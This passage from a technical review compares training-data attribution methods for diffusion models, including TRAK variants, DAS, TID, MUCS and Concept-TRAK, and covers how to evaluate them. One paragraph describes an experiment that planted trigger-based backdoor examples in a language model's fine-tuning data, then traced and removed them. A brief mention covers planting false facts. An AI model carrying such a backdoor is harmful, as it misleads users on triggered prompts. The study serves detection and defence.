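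For the removal test, they computed scores at t = 400 for 50 generated images, deleted the 200, 500 or 1,000 top-scored training images for each, and retrained. They used the retrained model only between t = 400 and t = 300, and the original model for the remaining steps. Using the retrained model for a single step would have had too small an effect to measure, while using it throughout would have mixed in the effects of other steps. For all three numbers of deletions, deleting the top-scored images shifted the distribution of final images more than deleting the training images most similar to the generated image.

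Training images that score highly at a single step can also affect the finished picture. Georgiev and colleagues deleted the images with the highest Journey TRAK scores at t = 300, retrained the model, and regenerated 60 CIFAR-10 pictures from the original random seeds. The comparison works because separately trained models produce nearly identical pictures from the same seed if their training data is the same. Deleting the high-scoring images changed the pictures more than deleting the most similar images did.

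### Step-specific scores against D-TRAK

Zheng and colleagues compared D-TRAK with Journey TRAK at individual timesteps, t = 400 and t = 300, the setting Journey TRAK was designed for. D-TRAK gives each training image one score for the whole generation, so they used the same scores at both timesteps. For Journey TRAK, they computed separate scores for each timestep and averaged them over eight models. For each of 60 generated images, they deleted the 1,000 top-scored training images, retrained the model, and compared the unfinished images from the original and retrained models. The table gives medians. A larger distance or a lower similarity means that deleting the training images had a larger effect.

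| Dataset and timestep | Distance, Journey TRAK | Distance, D-TRAK | Similarity, Journey TRAK | Similarity, D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, t = 400 | 6.63 | 7.39 | 0.961 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-2, t = 300 | 7.01 | 8.71 | 0.939 | 0.899 |
| ArtBench-2, t = 400 | 174.76 | 194.18 | 0.816 | 0.773 |
| ArtBench-2, t = 300 | 175.06 | 195.72 | 0.805 | 0.740 |

D-TRAK had a larger effect than Journey TRAK throughout, using one model to Journey TRAK's eight. But the methods differ in their output functions (the squared norm for D-TRAK, the loss for Journey TRAK) as well as their timesteps, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from step-specific scores. Testing Journey TRAK with the squared norm would have separated the two effects.

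The test also differs from the one Georgiev and colleagues designed. The retrained model generated the picture from the start, so changes at any step before t = 400 affected the result. This favours scores that cover the whole generation. Georgiev and colleagues also recommend averaging over more models, such as 50.

### Averaging the steps back together

If each step has its own scores, an obvious way to explain the finished image is to average them. Zheng and colleagues did this over the 50 steps they use to generate an image. The table gives the LDS on generated images, in percent, with the simple loss on the finished image as the target. The timestep counts refer to the training images' gradients.

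| Dataset | Journey TRAK, 10 timesteps | TRAK, 10 | Journey TRAK, 100 | TRAK, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 7.73 | 5.78 | 12.21 | 15.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.71 | 2.20 | 7.26 | 10.33 |
| CelebA | 6.53 | 7.02 | 10.87 | 14.71 |
| ArtBench-2 | 5.96 | 7.78 | 11.41 | 20.02 |
| ArtBench-5 | 7.59 | 8.79 | 13.31 | 19.54 |

With 100 timesteps, Journey TRAK does worse on every dataset. Georgiev and colleagues had already found that the scores for two steps about 500 timesteps apart were nearly uncorrelated, which is a reason to distrust averages over timesteps. For one generated picture of a red car, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score at the early steps, when the shape was forming, and the lowest at later ones. This is possibly because the generated car stood on a grey background. Averaging the scores would make this photograph look unimportant.

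Such cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because TRAK also averages over timesteps. In the double sum, the Gram matrix and the training images' gradients are the same at every step, so averaging the 50 sets of scores gives the same result as averaging the query's 50 gradients and computing the scores once. The averaged Journey TRAK is therefore TRAK with a different output function for the query.

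TRAK adds noise to the finished image and measures the loss on the noisy result. Journey TRAK measures the loss on the unfinished images instead. In the early steps, the best guess at the finished picture is a blur of everything that could still appear, so the average includes many pictures that barely resemble the one in the target. Zheng and colleagues therefore expected Journey TRAK's low scores, since Georgiev and colleagues designed it for unfinished images.

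With ten timesteps, Journey TRAK scores higher than TRAK on the two CIFAR datasets, probably because it still averages the query's gradient over 50 steps, while TRAK uses only ten for the query as well.

### Influence along the whole trajectory

One can also compare images by how the whole sequence develops over the timesteps, instead of averaging over them. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) does this with CADT, which uses the network's internal activations instead of gradients. CADT runs the network twice on the same noisy image with two different conditions, such as "red" and "blue", and tracks the strength and direction of the difference in activations over the timesteps. Training images score highly if their sequences resemble the query's, after a correction by an inverse matrix much like TRAK's.

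In a small model of coloured shapes, the timesteps from t = 300 to t = 100 contributed most to CADT's scores, for both shape and colour. These timesteps are much less noisy than those at which Georgiev and colleagues saw the horse form. The first result is about which timesteps help to match activations, and the second is about when the model determines a feature, so they don't conflict. But neither range is a safe default for gradient-based attribution.

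Zhang and colleagues also used Concept-TRAK, the gradient-based method for attributing single concepts, to find 12 pairs of butterfly photographs whose two photographs had almost the same score for a generated butterfly. They then split the scores into contributions from each combination of query timestep and training timestep, as in the double sum above. In the pair they show in detail, the two totals came from quite different timesteps. Across all 12 pairs, the network's internal responses to the two photographs differed more (a median distance of 0.656) than its responses to one photograph under different noise (0.451).

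Retraining provides the most direct evidence that influence varies over timesteps. Zhang and colleagues deleted all the pictures of one style from a balanced ArtBench-2 training set and compared the result with deleting the same number of pictures at random. Deleting a style raised the prediction error on new pictures of that style more than on pictures of the other style, and the effect varied across timesteps. The experiment didn't use attribution scores, so it supports the idea behind CADT but not its rankings.

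To evaluate the rankings, Zhang and colleagues mainly checked whether the top-scored images showed the right class or style. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, 51% of CADT's top five images belonged to the right group of related classes, compared with 45% for D-TRAK, 41% for TRAK and 11% for Journey TRAK. But an image can belong to the right group without having influenced the query. Zhang and colleagues also retrained models without CADT's top-scored images and found that the models changed more than when images were removed at random, but they did not run this test for D-TRAK or TRAK.

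## Measuring the change in the generated image itself

Most of the targets so far have been losses, but users of an image generator usually want to know which training images made a picture look the way it does. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the loss can't show this. Suppose a model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat. If we delete all the cats from the training data and retrain, the new model will probably generate a dog from the same random seed. Its loss on the dog may equal the old model's loss on the cat, because the loss measures how well training converged, not what is in the picture.

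However, this example compares losses on two different pictures. TRAK and D-TRAK predict how the loss changes on the original picture, the cat. A model that has never seen a cat should be worse at predicting the noise added to a cat picture, so that loss should rise. Zhang and colleagues observed such a rise when they deleted a whole style from ArtBench-2.

### Equal losses, different predictions

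Lin and colleagues also argue that two networks can be equally wrong in different directions, and this argument does apply to a fixed picture. Suppose again that an image has only two numbers. The added noise is (1.0, −1.0), and the original network predicts (0.9, −1.2). Two retrained networks might predict the following:

| Network | Prediction | Squared error | Squared norm | Squared distance from the original prediction |
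|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, −1.2) | 0.05 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Retrained A | (1.1, −0.8) | 0.05 | 1.85 | 0.20 |
| Retrained B | (1.2, −0.9) | 0.05 | 2.25 | 0.18 |

The loss misses both changes, and the squared norm misses the second. Lin and colleagues therefore want to predict the last column.

Lin and colleagues derive it from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write p for the original model's distribution over images, p′ for the retrained model's, and q for the distribution of the data. They interpret a change in the loss as KL(p‖q) − KL(p′‖q), the difference between the two models' distances from the data. They prefer to measure KL(p‖p′), the distance between the models, because two models can be equally far from the data and still far from each other. Their formula relating the two quantities omits a term, ∫(p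 − p′) log p′, but this reasoning doesn't depend on it.

At each step of the generation, both models draw the next image from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. The means differ only because the predicted noise differs, so the divergence at timestep t is the squared distance between the two models' predictions, times the factor that Ho and colleagues dropped from the training loss. Dropping it here too leaves the target of the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS):

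E ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε_θ′(xₜ, t)‖².

Here xₜ is the original picture with noise added, so DAS measures how differently the two models process noisy versions of that picture, not the picture that the retrained model would generate.

To test whether this target follows changes in the image, Lin and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-2, deleted 1,000 random training images, retrained, and regenerated pictures from the same seeds. Across 60 pairs of old and new pictures, pixel distance had a correlation of 0.257 with the difference in loss and 0.485 with the difference in predicted noise. The two pairs with the smallest difference in loss, 0.0007, were among the five whose pictures had changed most.

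This supports the new target only weakly. With 60 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.00 to 0.48 for the loss and from 0.26 to 0.66 for the predicted noise. Some advantage for the predicted noise is also expected, because the generator builds the image from these predictions. The test can't show whether DAS estimates its target well, because it involves no attribution scores.

### From the target to a formula

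The derivation follows TRAK's: linearize the prediction, then take one Newton step to estimate how deleting training image i moves the parameters. Because the loss is a squared error, the matrix R drops out. The result is

τᵢ = E ‖ g(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ gᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ) ‖²,

where g(x) and gᵢ are the gradients of the predicted noise for the query and for training image i, G is the Gram matrix, rᵢ is the training image's residual, and hᵢ = gᵢᵀG⁻¹gᵢ is its leverage.

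If the network returned a single number, the expression inside the bars would be Pregibon's estimate with the residual as the weighting term. But for a CIFAR image it returns 3,072, so gᵢ and hᵢ are both matrices and the division by 1 − hᵢ is meaningless as written. Computing the full matrices would also take thousands of backward passes for every image and timestep.

In practice, DAS also has to reduce the prediction to one number, although Lin and colleagues criticize the squared norm for doing this. Their published algorithm stores one residual per training image but doesn't specify the reduction, and later papers describe it differently. *Concept-TRAK* describes the DAS output as the 1-norm of the predicted noise. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) describes it in one place as the sum of the predicted numbers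 and in another as the denoising loss. Anyone reproducing DAS should take this detail from the released code, not the formula.

None of these three outputs would explain the results by itself. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-2 test images with 100 timesteps, the best of them, the 1-norm, had an LDS of about 30. DAS scored 42.02 in the same setting. The optional normalization of gradients and residuals at each timestep added little more than a point at most, and the algorithm leaves out the leverage correction. Most of the gain over D-TRAK therefore probably comes from the residual weights or from squaring the result.

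### Judging a squared score by the loss

DAS had a higher LDS than D-TRAK on every dataset. The table gives the results with 100 timesteps, in percent.

| Dataset | Test images, D-TRAK | Test images, DAS | Generated images, D-TRAK | Generated images, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 33.74 | 43.08 | 25.67 | 30.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.56 | 33.23 | 16.11 | 23.69 |
| CelebA | 28.69 | 33.79 | 21.47 | 30.68 |
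| ArtBench-2 | 32.38 | 40.77 | 26.53 | 32.31 |
| ArtBench-5 | 27.46 | 37.67 | 23.85 | 32.77 |

On test images, DAS with 10 timesteps also scored higher than D-TRAK with 100, though only barely on CIFAR-2 (33.90 against 33.74).

The odd thing about these numbers is their target, which is the simple loss. Lin and colleagues reject the loss as a measure of change and then evaluate their method by how well it predicts the loss. They defend this in an appendix by claiming that both targets rank the retrained models in the same order. Write d for the original model's prediction minus the retrained model's. Expanding the squares gives

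L(θ) − L(θ′) = E‖d‖² − 2E[d · (ε − ε_θ′)].

Lin and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign, but this doesn't affect their argument because they then set the term to zero. Their reason is that the error of an optimal predictor is uncorrelated with any function of the predictor's input. This is true on average over the images for which the predictor is optimal, but not in general for one fixed image, and a real network isn't optimal.

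Setting the term to zero would also imply that no retrained model could have a higher loss on the query than the original model, however much data was removed, because a squared distance can't be negative. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the loss rose when they deleted influential images.

The appendix also contradicts the reason for using DAS. Network B in the table of predictions has the same loss as the original network only because the last term cancels the squared distance (both are 0.18). If this term were always zero, the change in loss would equal the squared distance, and the loss would be a good target.

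So the LDS results need another explanation. Non-negative scores are not a problem in themselves. All the subsets in the LDS are the same size, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking of the sums. But squaring discards the direction of an effect, so a training image that lowers the query's loss gets the same score as one that raises it by the same amount.

Squared distances also aren't additive. Suppose that deleting either of two images shifts the prediction by (0.3, 0.3), and that the shifts add when both are deleted. Each deletion gives a squared distance of 0.18, so the scores sum to 0.36, but deleting both images gives 0.72. If the two shifts were in opposite directions, the scores would still sum to 0.36, but deleting both images would give 0.

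Squaring could still improve the LDS if the few images with strong effects mostly lower the query's loss. Squaring makes a raw score of 5 count 25 times as much as a raw score of 1, which suppresses the many small, noisy scores, much as soft-thresholding does in TRAK. Squaring D-TRAK's scores would be an easy test of this, but Lin and colleagues don't report one.

Lin and colleagues' removal test suits DAS better because it doesn't involve the loss and counts a change in any direction. They followed Zheng and colleagues' procedure, deleting 1,000 training images for each generated picture. The median distance between old and new pictures was 10.58 for DAS and 8.97 for D-TRAK on CIFAR-2, and 203.76 and 187.61 on ArtBench-2. The median CLIP similarity was 0.83 for DAS and 0.88 for D-TRAK on CIFAR-2, and 0.71 and 0.77 on ArtBench-2. These CLIP figures assume that Lin and colleagues swapped the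 names of the two datasets in their text, as they probably did. Here too, part of the gain may come from squaring, since DAS also selects images with large negative raw scores, which D-TRAK would leave in the training set.

### Comparing score functions

Liu and colleagues start from nearly the same target as DAS but derive it differently. The score function of a diffusion model (unrelated to attribution scores) is the gradient of a noisy image's log-probability with respect to the image. It points towards more probable images, and the generator follows it step by step. Liu and colleagues define a training image's influence as the expected squared difference between the score functions of the original and retrained models, measured at noisy versions of the query.

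For a network that predicts noise, the score function is −ε_θ(xₜ, t)/√(1 − ᾱₜ). The new target is therefore the DAS target with the difference at each timestep divided by 1 − ᾱₜ. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, this multiplies the difference by 10,000 at t = 1 and by about 1.1 at t = 500. The definition has the advantage of also covering diffusion models that predict something other than noise, such as the clean image.

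Their method, TID (Training-data Influence via score Discrepancy), departs from this definition in several ways. It sums the network's output into one number before differentiating. It also leaves out the timestep weights, the residual and the leverage. The score is

τᵢ = E[(g(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ gᵢ)²],

with normalized gradients and a layer-by-layer approximation to G in place of random projection. For every comparison, the query and the training image get the same noise level and the same noise.

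TID squares each comparison before averaging over noise levels, while the practical version of DAS averages the gradients first and squares at the end. If an image's comparison with the query is +1 at one noise level and −1 at another, averaging first gives 0 and squaring first gives 1. TID therefore keeps influences that change sign during generation, such as the influence of the red car on grass in Georgiev and colleagues' experiment.

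Using the sum is harder to reconcile with the definition. If retraining moves a prediction from (0.9, −1.2) to (1.2, −1.5), the squared distance is 0.18 but the sum stays at −0.3, so a method that differentiates only the sum cannot detect the change.

### Unlearning the generated picture

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, make the model forget the generated image and look for training images that it then handles worse. This reverses the experiment in which the model forgets a training image and is tested on the generated one. When the measurement is the training loss, the influence function ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(zᵢ) stays the same if the generated image z and the training image zᵢ are swapped, so the two experiments should agree for small changes. The reversed experiment needs only one round of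 unlearning per generated image, however many training images there are.

Their method, MUCS, copies the trained model and continues training it on the ordinary data while pushing up its loss on the generated picture. It stops when this loss reaches 95% of the loss of an untrained network. Then it computes, for each training image,

(L₂ − L₁) / (|L₂| + |L₁| + 0.001),

where L₁ is the loss before unlearning and L₂ the loss after, and averages the result over 100 fixed combinations of noise level and noise. Dividing by the losses makes the change relative. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives only 0.09.

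MUCS measures the training loss, which Lin and colleagues consider unsuitable. It doesn't compare gradients or use a Gram matrix, so it has no feature output in TRAK's sense.

### Which method finds the images that matter?

Both 2026 papers use the same removal test. It generates 20 pictures, selects the top-scored 2% of the training set for each, deletes all the selected images together, and retrains the model from scratch. It then regenerates the pictures from the same starting noise. Because the selections for different pictures overlap, most methods removed between a quarter and a third of the training set rather than 40%.

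Liu and colleagues measured how much the pictures had changed with four similarity measures, including SSIM, which compares local structure, and CLIP similarity, which compares content. For each measure, they calculated an AUC, which is the chance that a picture regenerated after a method's deletions has changed more than one regenerated after random deletions. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the method's deletions always changed the picture more. The table gives their results, averaged over the four measures and six runs.

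| Dataset | CLIP similarity | D-TRAK | DAS | MUCS | TID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.835 |
| ArtBench-10 | 0.590 | 0.720 | 0.804 | 0.850 | 0.889 |
| MS-COCO | 0.704 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.738 | 0.783 |

In Serrà and colleagues' experiments, MUCS scored 0.897, 0.843 and 0.757 on the three datasets, DAS scored 0.786, 0.762 and 0.715, and D-TRAK scored 0.702, 0.748 and 0.713. DAS beats D-TRAK in all six comparisons without the advantage of having the loss as the target, though the difference on MS-COCO is as small as 0.002. On that dataset, deleting the images most similar to the query works about as well as either method. These are not fully independent replications, since Serrà is an author of both papers and both groups had to adapt DAS and D-TRAK to a different kind of diffusion model.

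MUCS uses only losses, yet the training images it selects change the generated image more than those selected by DAS. This weakens the claim that loss can't track image content. Unlearning alone doesn't explain the result, because two older unlearning methods scored only 0.539 and 0.548 on CIFAR-10.

Reusing the same noise seems to matter more than how the change in loss is calculated. When Serrà and colleagues drew new noise for each loss instead of reusing the same 100 combinations, the average AUC on MS-COCO fell from 0.757 to about 0.61. Replacing the relative change in loss with a plain subtraction lowered it only to about 0.71. The loss of a single image can vary enough between noise draws to hide the effect of unlearning.

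Liu and colleagues changed one part of TID at a time on CIFAR-10, which gives a direct comparison of output functions.

| Version of TID | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| As used, with the summed output | 0.835 |
| Squared norm of the output | 0.814 |
| Training loss | 0.757 |
| Different noise for query and training images | 0.758 |
| Gradients not normalized | 0.783 |
| With the residual | 0.832 |
| With the residual and leverage correction | 0.838 |
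| With another approximation to the curvature | 0.792 |

The loss again produces the worst features, even though this method doesn't use TRAK's projected Gram matrix. So the advantage of the squared norm isn't limited to TRAK, at least when the test measures how much the generated image changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues got good results with loss gradients, but they were predicting the loss and used a formula that doesn't square the comparisons.

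These models predict the clean image instead of the noise, so the summed output is roughly the brightness of the predicted image, and the squared norm is the sum of its squared pixel values. Like Zheng and colleagues' average of the predicted noise, neither measures what the image shows, which makes the success of the summed output more puzzling.

The output function also accounts for only part of the difference between methods. With the training loss, TID still scored about as high as DAS and well above D-TRAK. Using different noise for the query and the training images lowered the score as much as switching from the sum to the loss. The residual and the leverage correction made almost no difference, which suggests that DAS's advantage over D-TRAK does not come from the residual weights, although TID applies them differently.

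The fastest method depends on the number of queries. Serrà and colleagues measured 23 minutes per CIFAR-10 picture for MUCS on one H100 processor, compared with 67 for DAS and 57 for D-TRAK. But once DAS has stored its training gradients, it can reuse them to answer a new query in less than a second, while MUCS has to unlearn each picture separately. TID also repeats its work on the training set for every query. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues trained a small network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. TIDE takes milliseconds per query and had AUCs of 0.858, 0.850 and 0.748 on the three datasets, slightly above TID on CIFAR-10.

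### Attributing one concept in a picture

Sometimes a user wants to explain only one part of a generated image. If a model draws Pikachu in pencil, the character's owner wants to find the training images from which the model learned Pikachu. Attribution for the whole image tends to return other pencil drawings instead.

*Concept-TRAK* addresses this with one loss for the concept and another for the training images. Both have the form

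‖stop(ε_θ + v) − ε_θ‖²,

where "stop" means that the software treats the contents of the brackets as constant when it differentiates. The value of this loss is just ‖v‖², which is of no interest. Its gradient is −2vᵀ∇ε_θ, a weighted sum of the gradients of the predicted numbers. Instead of taking the residual or the prediction as the weights, Concept-TRAK lets the designer choose them directly, as v.

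For the concept, v is proportional to the difference between the noise predicted with the prompt "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and with the prompt "pencil drawing". Image generators use similar differences to steer a picture towards its prompt. Both prompts include the pencil style, so most of its effect should cancel.

For a training image xᵢ, v is proportional to the gradient of ‖x̂ₜ − xᵢ‖² with respect to the noisy image, where x̂ₜ is the network's one-step guess at the clean image. The error in this guess is a multiple of the residual, so the weights are still the residual, but multiplied by a matrix that describes how the guess changes with the noisy image.

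The concept's gradient and the training image's gradient then go into the usual influence formula, one on each side of the inverse matrix. The concept loss is a legitimate measurement on the query's side, but on the training image's side the formula needs the gradient of the loss the model was trained on. Concept-TRAK replaces that loss too, on the grounds that it gives noisy gradients. For the same reason, it makes noisy versions of each training image by running the generator backwards from it, which gives the same versions every time, instead of adding random noise. It also normalizes the gradients.

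The method can explain a concept in general or as it appears in one picture. For "dog" in general, it averages the concept's gradient over many generated pictures. For one picture of a bulldog-like dog, it uses only the noisy images from which the model generated that picture. The highest-scoring training images in that case show similar dogs.

*Concept-TRAK* reports large improvements over earlier attribution methods on synthetic images, celebrity portraits and an existing benchmark, AbC. On the first two, the gains were largest for concept combinations that the training set didn't contain. AbC measures whether a method retrieves the right training images, so a high score doesn't establish that a model retrained without those images would lose the concept.

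## How to test a choice of output

The experiments on output functions are hard to compare because they often differ in several ways at once: in the target, the damping, the number of timesteps and the measure of success. Someone choosing an output for their own model can run a cleaner test:

1. Choose the target output from the question, before computing any scores.
2. Check that the target depends on which examples are in the training set.
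3. Compare the candidate feature outputs by their LDS against that one target, on the same retrained models.
4. Tune the damping and projection size for each candidate, on queries and subsets that the final score doesn't use.
5. Delete the top-scored examples, retrain, and measure the target again.

### Choosing the target

Changing the target output can change the correct attribution, even when nothing is approximated. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing and computed exactly how one extra training step on each example would change the model's output on a query. The loss and the margin ranked the training examples identically, but the raw score of the correct class gave a very different ranking. They call this specification mismatch, as opposed to approximation error, where a method misestimates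 a fixed target.

They also fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted examples that taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared. TracIn found the planted examples with an average precision of 0.872 when the query's output was the raw score of the answer token, and 0.481 when it was the loss on the whole response. Random ranking scored 0.105. The model had given the planted answer to 80.9% of triggered prompts. Deleting the 10% of examples that ranked highest when TracIn used the answer-token score cut this to about 5%.

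Most of a response is explanation, so averaging the loss over the whole response gives the answer little weight. In another experiment, some training examples had mismatched explanations. Dot products of gradients identified these examples with a precision of 0.596 when the output function was the loss on the explanation, but only 0.242 when it was the margin of the answer.

### Is the target predictable?

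A simple check is to train two models with different random seeds on each of several subsets of the training data, then correlate the two models' outputs across subsets. If the correlation is close to zero, the output depends mostly on the seed, and no attribution method can predict it well.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this noise for three tasks in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let v be the variance between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance between subsets once seed noise is removed. The outputs from two seeds then have a correlation of 1/(1 + v) across subsets. If outputs are averaged over s seeds per subset, their correlation with the scores is the noise-free correlation multiplied by 1/√(1 + v/s).

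| Task and target | v, median query | Correlation between two seeds | Factor with one seed | Factor with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, margin | 3.43 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI, margin | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, loss | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Even perfect attribution scores would therefore reach an LDS of only about 0.77 on a typical CIFAR-10 query with five seeds. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but Vary and colleagues found that rank correlation differed from it by at most about 0.02. By estimating the noise from as few as two seeds and correcting for it, they reproduce a five-seed LDS with between a half and a fifth as many retrained models.

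Results for image generators can also vary a lot between training seeds. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tested flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models, by retraining them without clusters of training images. The most influential cluster was the same across seeds only 25% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

A target can also depend strongly on the training set, but not as a sum of separate effects from each example. In one experiment in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, a model that allows for joint effects predicted retraining results with a rank correlation of 0.164, while adding up individual scores derived from the same model gave an LDS of 0.031. So if results agree across seeds but every feature output has an LDS near zero, interactions between training examples are a likely cause.

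### Cost and sampling error

Park and colleagues' LDS benchmark requires retraining 500 models per dataset, five on each of 100 subsets containing half the training data. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark requires 192 models, three on each of 64 subsets. *Daunce* (2025), which proposes another attribution method, ran a larger test with 2,000 subsets and 10,000 queries.

The same retrained models work for any number of feature outputs. For a diffusion model, however, measuring the target also takes a lot of compute. Zheng and colleagues use 1,000 timesteps and three noise draws, which for 2,000 images and 192 models requires about 1.2 billion runs of the network.

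If the scores are unrelated to the target, the rank correlation for one query has a standard error of 1/√(m−1) with m subsets. This is 0.13 for 64 subsets and 0.10 for 100. Averaging over 1,000 independent queries would reduce 0.13 to 0.004. But the queries aren't independent, because they share the same retrained models. One bad training run can raise the loss on many queries at once.

Even a small correlation between the errors for different queries can make the standard error much larger. If the average correlation is 0.015, the standard error with 1,000 queries is 0.016, instead of the 0.004 it would be if the errors were independent. Using 10,000 queries lowers it only to 0.015, so adding subsets would help more than adding queries.

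Zheng and colleagues estimated their standard errors by resampling the subsets, which takes the shared models into account. The errors were about 0.004 for TRAK and D-TRAK on CIFAR-2, roughly what independent queries would give, but 0.016 for pixel similarity on CelebA's generated images. Pixel similarity probably favours many of the same training images for every query, so its errors don't average out across queries. When comparing two feature outputs, it helps to resample the subsets and compute the difference in LDS each time, because errors common to both cancel.

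Using few subsets also biases the LDS towards zero, by about 1.5% with 64 subsets and 20% with four. This bias can't favour one feature output much over another, but it matters for the absolute score. Vary and colleagues remove it with a standard statistical correction. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as those from 96 without it.

When comparing feature outputs, it is also better to spend compute on extra subsets than on extra seeds. Seed noise shrinks every candidate's correlation on a query by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is best. With N models and s seeds per subset, the ratio of the correlation to its standard error is proportional to √(N/(s + v)), where v is the seed-noise variance divided by the variance between subsets. This ratio is largest when s = 1. At CIFAR-10's noise level, 500 subsets with one seed each would give a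 ratio 38% higher than Park and colleagues' design. Using 250 subsets with two seeds each would give a ratio 25% higher and also provide an estimate of the noise.

### Noise in the scores

The attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which model supplied the gradients. Vary and colleagues model the effect of this noise in the same way. With E models, it multiplies the correlation by 1/√(1 + c/E), where c is the noise ratio of the scores. One can use this formula to forecast how a feature output would perform in a large ensemble.

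Fitting the formula to Zheng and colleagues' results for one and two models, on test images with 100 timesteps, gives these forecasts (LDS in percent):

| Dataset and feature output | One model | Two models | Eight models, forecast | Eight models, measured | Unlimited models, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, simple loss | 25.5 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-2, squared norm | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.7 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
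| ArtBench-2, simple loss | 28.2 | 31.2 | 34.3 | 33.9 | 35.5 |
| ArtBench-2, squared norm | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 |

The forecasts for eight models are all within half a point of the measured scores. The squared norm would keep its lead on CIFAR-2 no matter how many models were averaged, but the simple loss would catch up on ArtBench-2. The last column is a rough extrapolation, so the simple loss's one-point lead there means little.

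### Tuning without the test set

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one kind of influence function. A larger projection makes the LDS depend more on the damping, because it brings the Gram matrix closer to singular. This explains why TRAK's LDS fell when the projection became too large. The paper showed that larger projections help once the damping is tuned, so the two settings need to be tuned together.

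They also propose a way to choose the damping λ without retraining. Let g be the gradient of the query's output and F the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ over the training examples. For k = 1, 2 and 3, compute

tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg,

and choose the λ for which t₂/√(t₁t₃), averaged over some queries, is closest to 0.5. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as λ grows. It stays the same if all the gradients are multiplied by a constant and λ by the constant's square, so outputs with shorter gradients automatically get less damping. The threshold of 0.5 is empirical. It worked well for TRAK on image classifiers and a music model, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on diffusion models.

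Anyone who tunes on retrained models instead should set aside training subsets as well as queries. New queries measured on the same models share the same training noise, so they aren't an independent test. To choose TRAK's soft threshold on CIFAR-10 without extra models, Park and colleagues tuned on the ensemble's own models when there were at least 20, and kept the evaluation models for the final score.

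### Confirming with a removal test

The LDS compares random halves of the training set, so an output can score well if its attributions get thousands of small effects roughly right. A removal test checks whether the highest-ranked examples matter. The test should measure the target chosen at the start, as well as any visible change in a picture.

Removal tests can require training more models than the LDS because each feature output selects different examples to delete. Zheng and colleagues' design, which *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* also follows, needs 60 retrained models per feature output, one for each generated image. Comparing four feature outputs therefore takes 240 models, more than the 192 for the whole LDS benchmark.

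Deleting the top examples for many queries together takes less compute than testing each query separately. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, plants false facts in the training data, for example by changing "Italy" to "Canada". It deletes the ten top-ranked examples for each entity, retrains, and counts how often the model still repeats the false facts. But one query's deletions can affect the result for another.

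*GUDA* (2026) instead checks attribution scores against models retrained without one group of images, such as a CIFAR-10 class. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, ten retrained models are enough to test every query and every feature output, but this test can't check whether the ranking within a class is right.

A removal test should also include a control that removes the training images most similar to the query. In the flow-matching experiments, similarity between image features matched the effects of retraining better than any other method tested on the main model.

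### Comparisons that mislead

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The target is mostly training randomness | Different seeds disagree on the same subsets, and every feature output scores near zero |
| Tuning on the test benchmark | The winner's lead shrinks on new subsets |
| Unequal damping or numbers of timesteps | The order changes when both outputs get the same range of settings |
| A new target mistaken for a better method | The old features also score higher against the new target |
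| Scores with the wrong sign | The LDS is clearly negative, and deleting "helpful" examples improves the output |

Tuning on the benchmark matters most when results are close. Neighbouring damping values give similar scores, so Zheng and colleagues probably inflated their results by only a fraction of a point when they searched for the damping value on the benchmark. That is too little to explain the squared norm's lead of about ten points over the simple loss, but enough to make the squared norm's half-point lead over the 1-norm meaningless.

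Using different numbers of timesteps for each output function can make a comparison more likely to favor the wrong one. On CIFAR-2 test images, the maximum norm with 1,000 timesteps beats the simple loss with 100, but not the simple loss with 1,000.

A new target can raise the LDS just by being less noisy. Suppose the scores for two targets are equally good, and both would have a correlation of 0.4 without seed noise. With three seeds per subset, the correlation would be 0.39 for a target as stable as the QNLI margin and 0.27 for one as noisy as the CIFAR-10 margin.

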